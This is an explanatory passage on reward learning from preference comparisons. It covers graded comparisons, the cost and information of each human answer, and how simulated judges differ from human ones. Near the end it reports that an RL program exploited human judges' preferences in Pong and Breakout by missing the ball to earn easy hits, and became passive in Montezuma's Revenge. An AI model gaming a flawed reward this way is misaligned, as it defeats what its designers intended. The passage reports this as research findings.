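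The learner first uses comparisons to learn what each value means, as a reward function that everybody shares. It then uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer from each person's behaviour how much weight they give each value. The first stage needs comparisons because optimal demonstrations don't show how the poorer options rank, and someone who balances several values will often choose an option that is poor by one of them.

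Each comparison in this method is graded. It records the preferred trajectory and the Bradley–Terry probability y of that preference, calculated from the returns according to one value. The learner can therefore work out the exact difference in return. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that p + 1 well-chosen trajectories determine a linear reward with p features. The delivery robot has two features, so three routes are enough. If A beats D with y = 0.731 and D beats B with y = 0.731, both differences are 1. Then −w₁ − 2w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w = (3, −2). If the same two comparisons recorded only the preferred route, they would show only that w₁/|w₂| is between 1 and 2.

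The researchers tested the method on a simulated fire, where a firefighter weighs professionalism against saving lives no matter what, and on a road network from Shanghai with three values. They used 10,000 comparisons per value for the fire and 7,000 for the roads. For various weightings of the values, the learned reward functions predicted at least 98% of preferences between random trajectories for the fire and all of them for the roads. For the fire, the second stage recovered the weights to within about 0.002.

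In the road network, the learner did not always recover the true weights. One simulated driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67 for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and the learner inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Both sets of weights produced practically identical routes, because faster roads in this network also save fuel. The error would matter if that stopped being true, for example because the driver bought an electric car. Comparing a faster route with one that saves more fuel could correct the error, but only if the network contains such a pair.

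### What a comparison costs and how much it reveals

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues (2017), contractors took three to five seconds to answer each question. About 5,000 answers for one Atari game took five hours, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Human judgement was therefore already as large an expense as computing, even though the game was simple and the judges were untrained.

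Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 answers an hour, so their full set of 6,800 took about nine hours. The demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game at the speed of play they assume. The program typically needed half as much human time to reach the same performance with demonstrations as without them.

A choice between two clips contains at most one bit of information. If a judge errs at random in 5–10% of cases, the rate Ibarz and colleagues observed, the maximum falls to 0.71–0.53 bits. At 750 answers an hour, that is about 400 to 535 bits, in line with their estimate of a few hundred.

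The theory can make these numbers look better than they are, because the volume of feasible weights is a misleading measure of progress when there are many weights. Daniel Brown and colleagues prove for D-REX that k random, error-free comparisons can shrink this volume to 1/2ᵏ of its original size, so seven can remove 99% of it. But halving the range of each of 20 weights means shrinking the volume by a factor of about a million, which takes 20 perfectly informative answers. Real questions also overlap. In the robot example, three of the six route comparisons gave the same condition.

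Early experiments had little success in reducing this waste by choosing questions more carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks and asked for comparisons of the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, but this made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found the method no better than choosing pairs at random.

Clip length made a clearer difference. On the robotics tasks, single frames were much less informative than clips. Longer clips gave more information per question but less per second of video, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length.

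### Simulated judges

Most of these comparisons came from a simulated judge rather than from people. The judge calculates the true score of both clips and prefers the higher-scoring one, which makes thousands of runs practical. Ibarz and colleagues used such a judge in most of their experiments. All of LEOPARD's comparisons and demonstrations were simulated, as were the graded comparisons of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. LEOPARD's judge made mistakes, but they followed the Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumes, so the experiments could not show what happens when that model is wrong.

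The two older studies compared human answers with simulated ones, although most of their human results come from a single run per task. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except with a four-legged robot, where human answers worked better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In most Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found human answers similar to or slightly worse than the same number of simulated ones, and often about as good as 40% fewer simulated ones. Ibarz and colleagues found human answers clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider.

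Random mistakes explain only part of the gap. When the researchers added errors to the simulated answers at the human rate, performance suffered badly only in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that people rewarded something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points, so the program sometimes gained by missing the ball and collecting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the score does not penalise, and the program became passive. These judges may have been trying to help by rewarding what usually leads to success, much as people judge clips by their prospects as well as their immediate rewards. In Enduro, the same habit had improved the result. An experiment with simulated judges cannot show whether this habit will help or hurt, because their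 answers are designed to follow the score.
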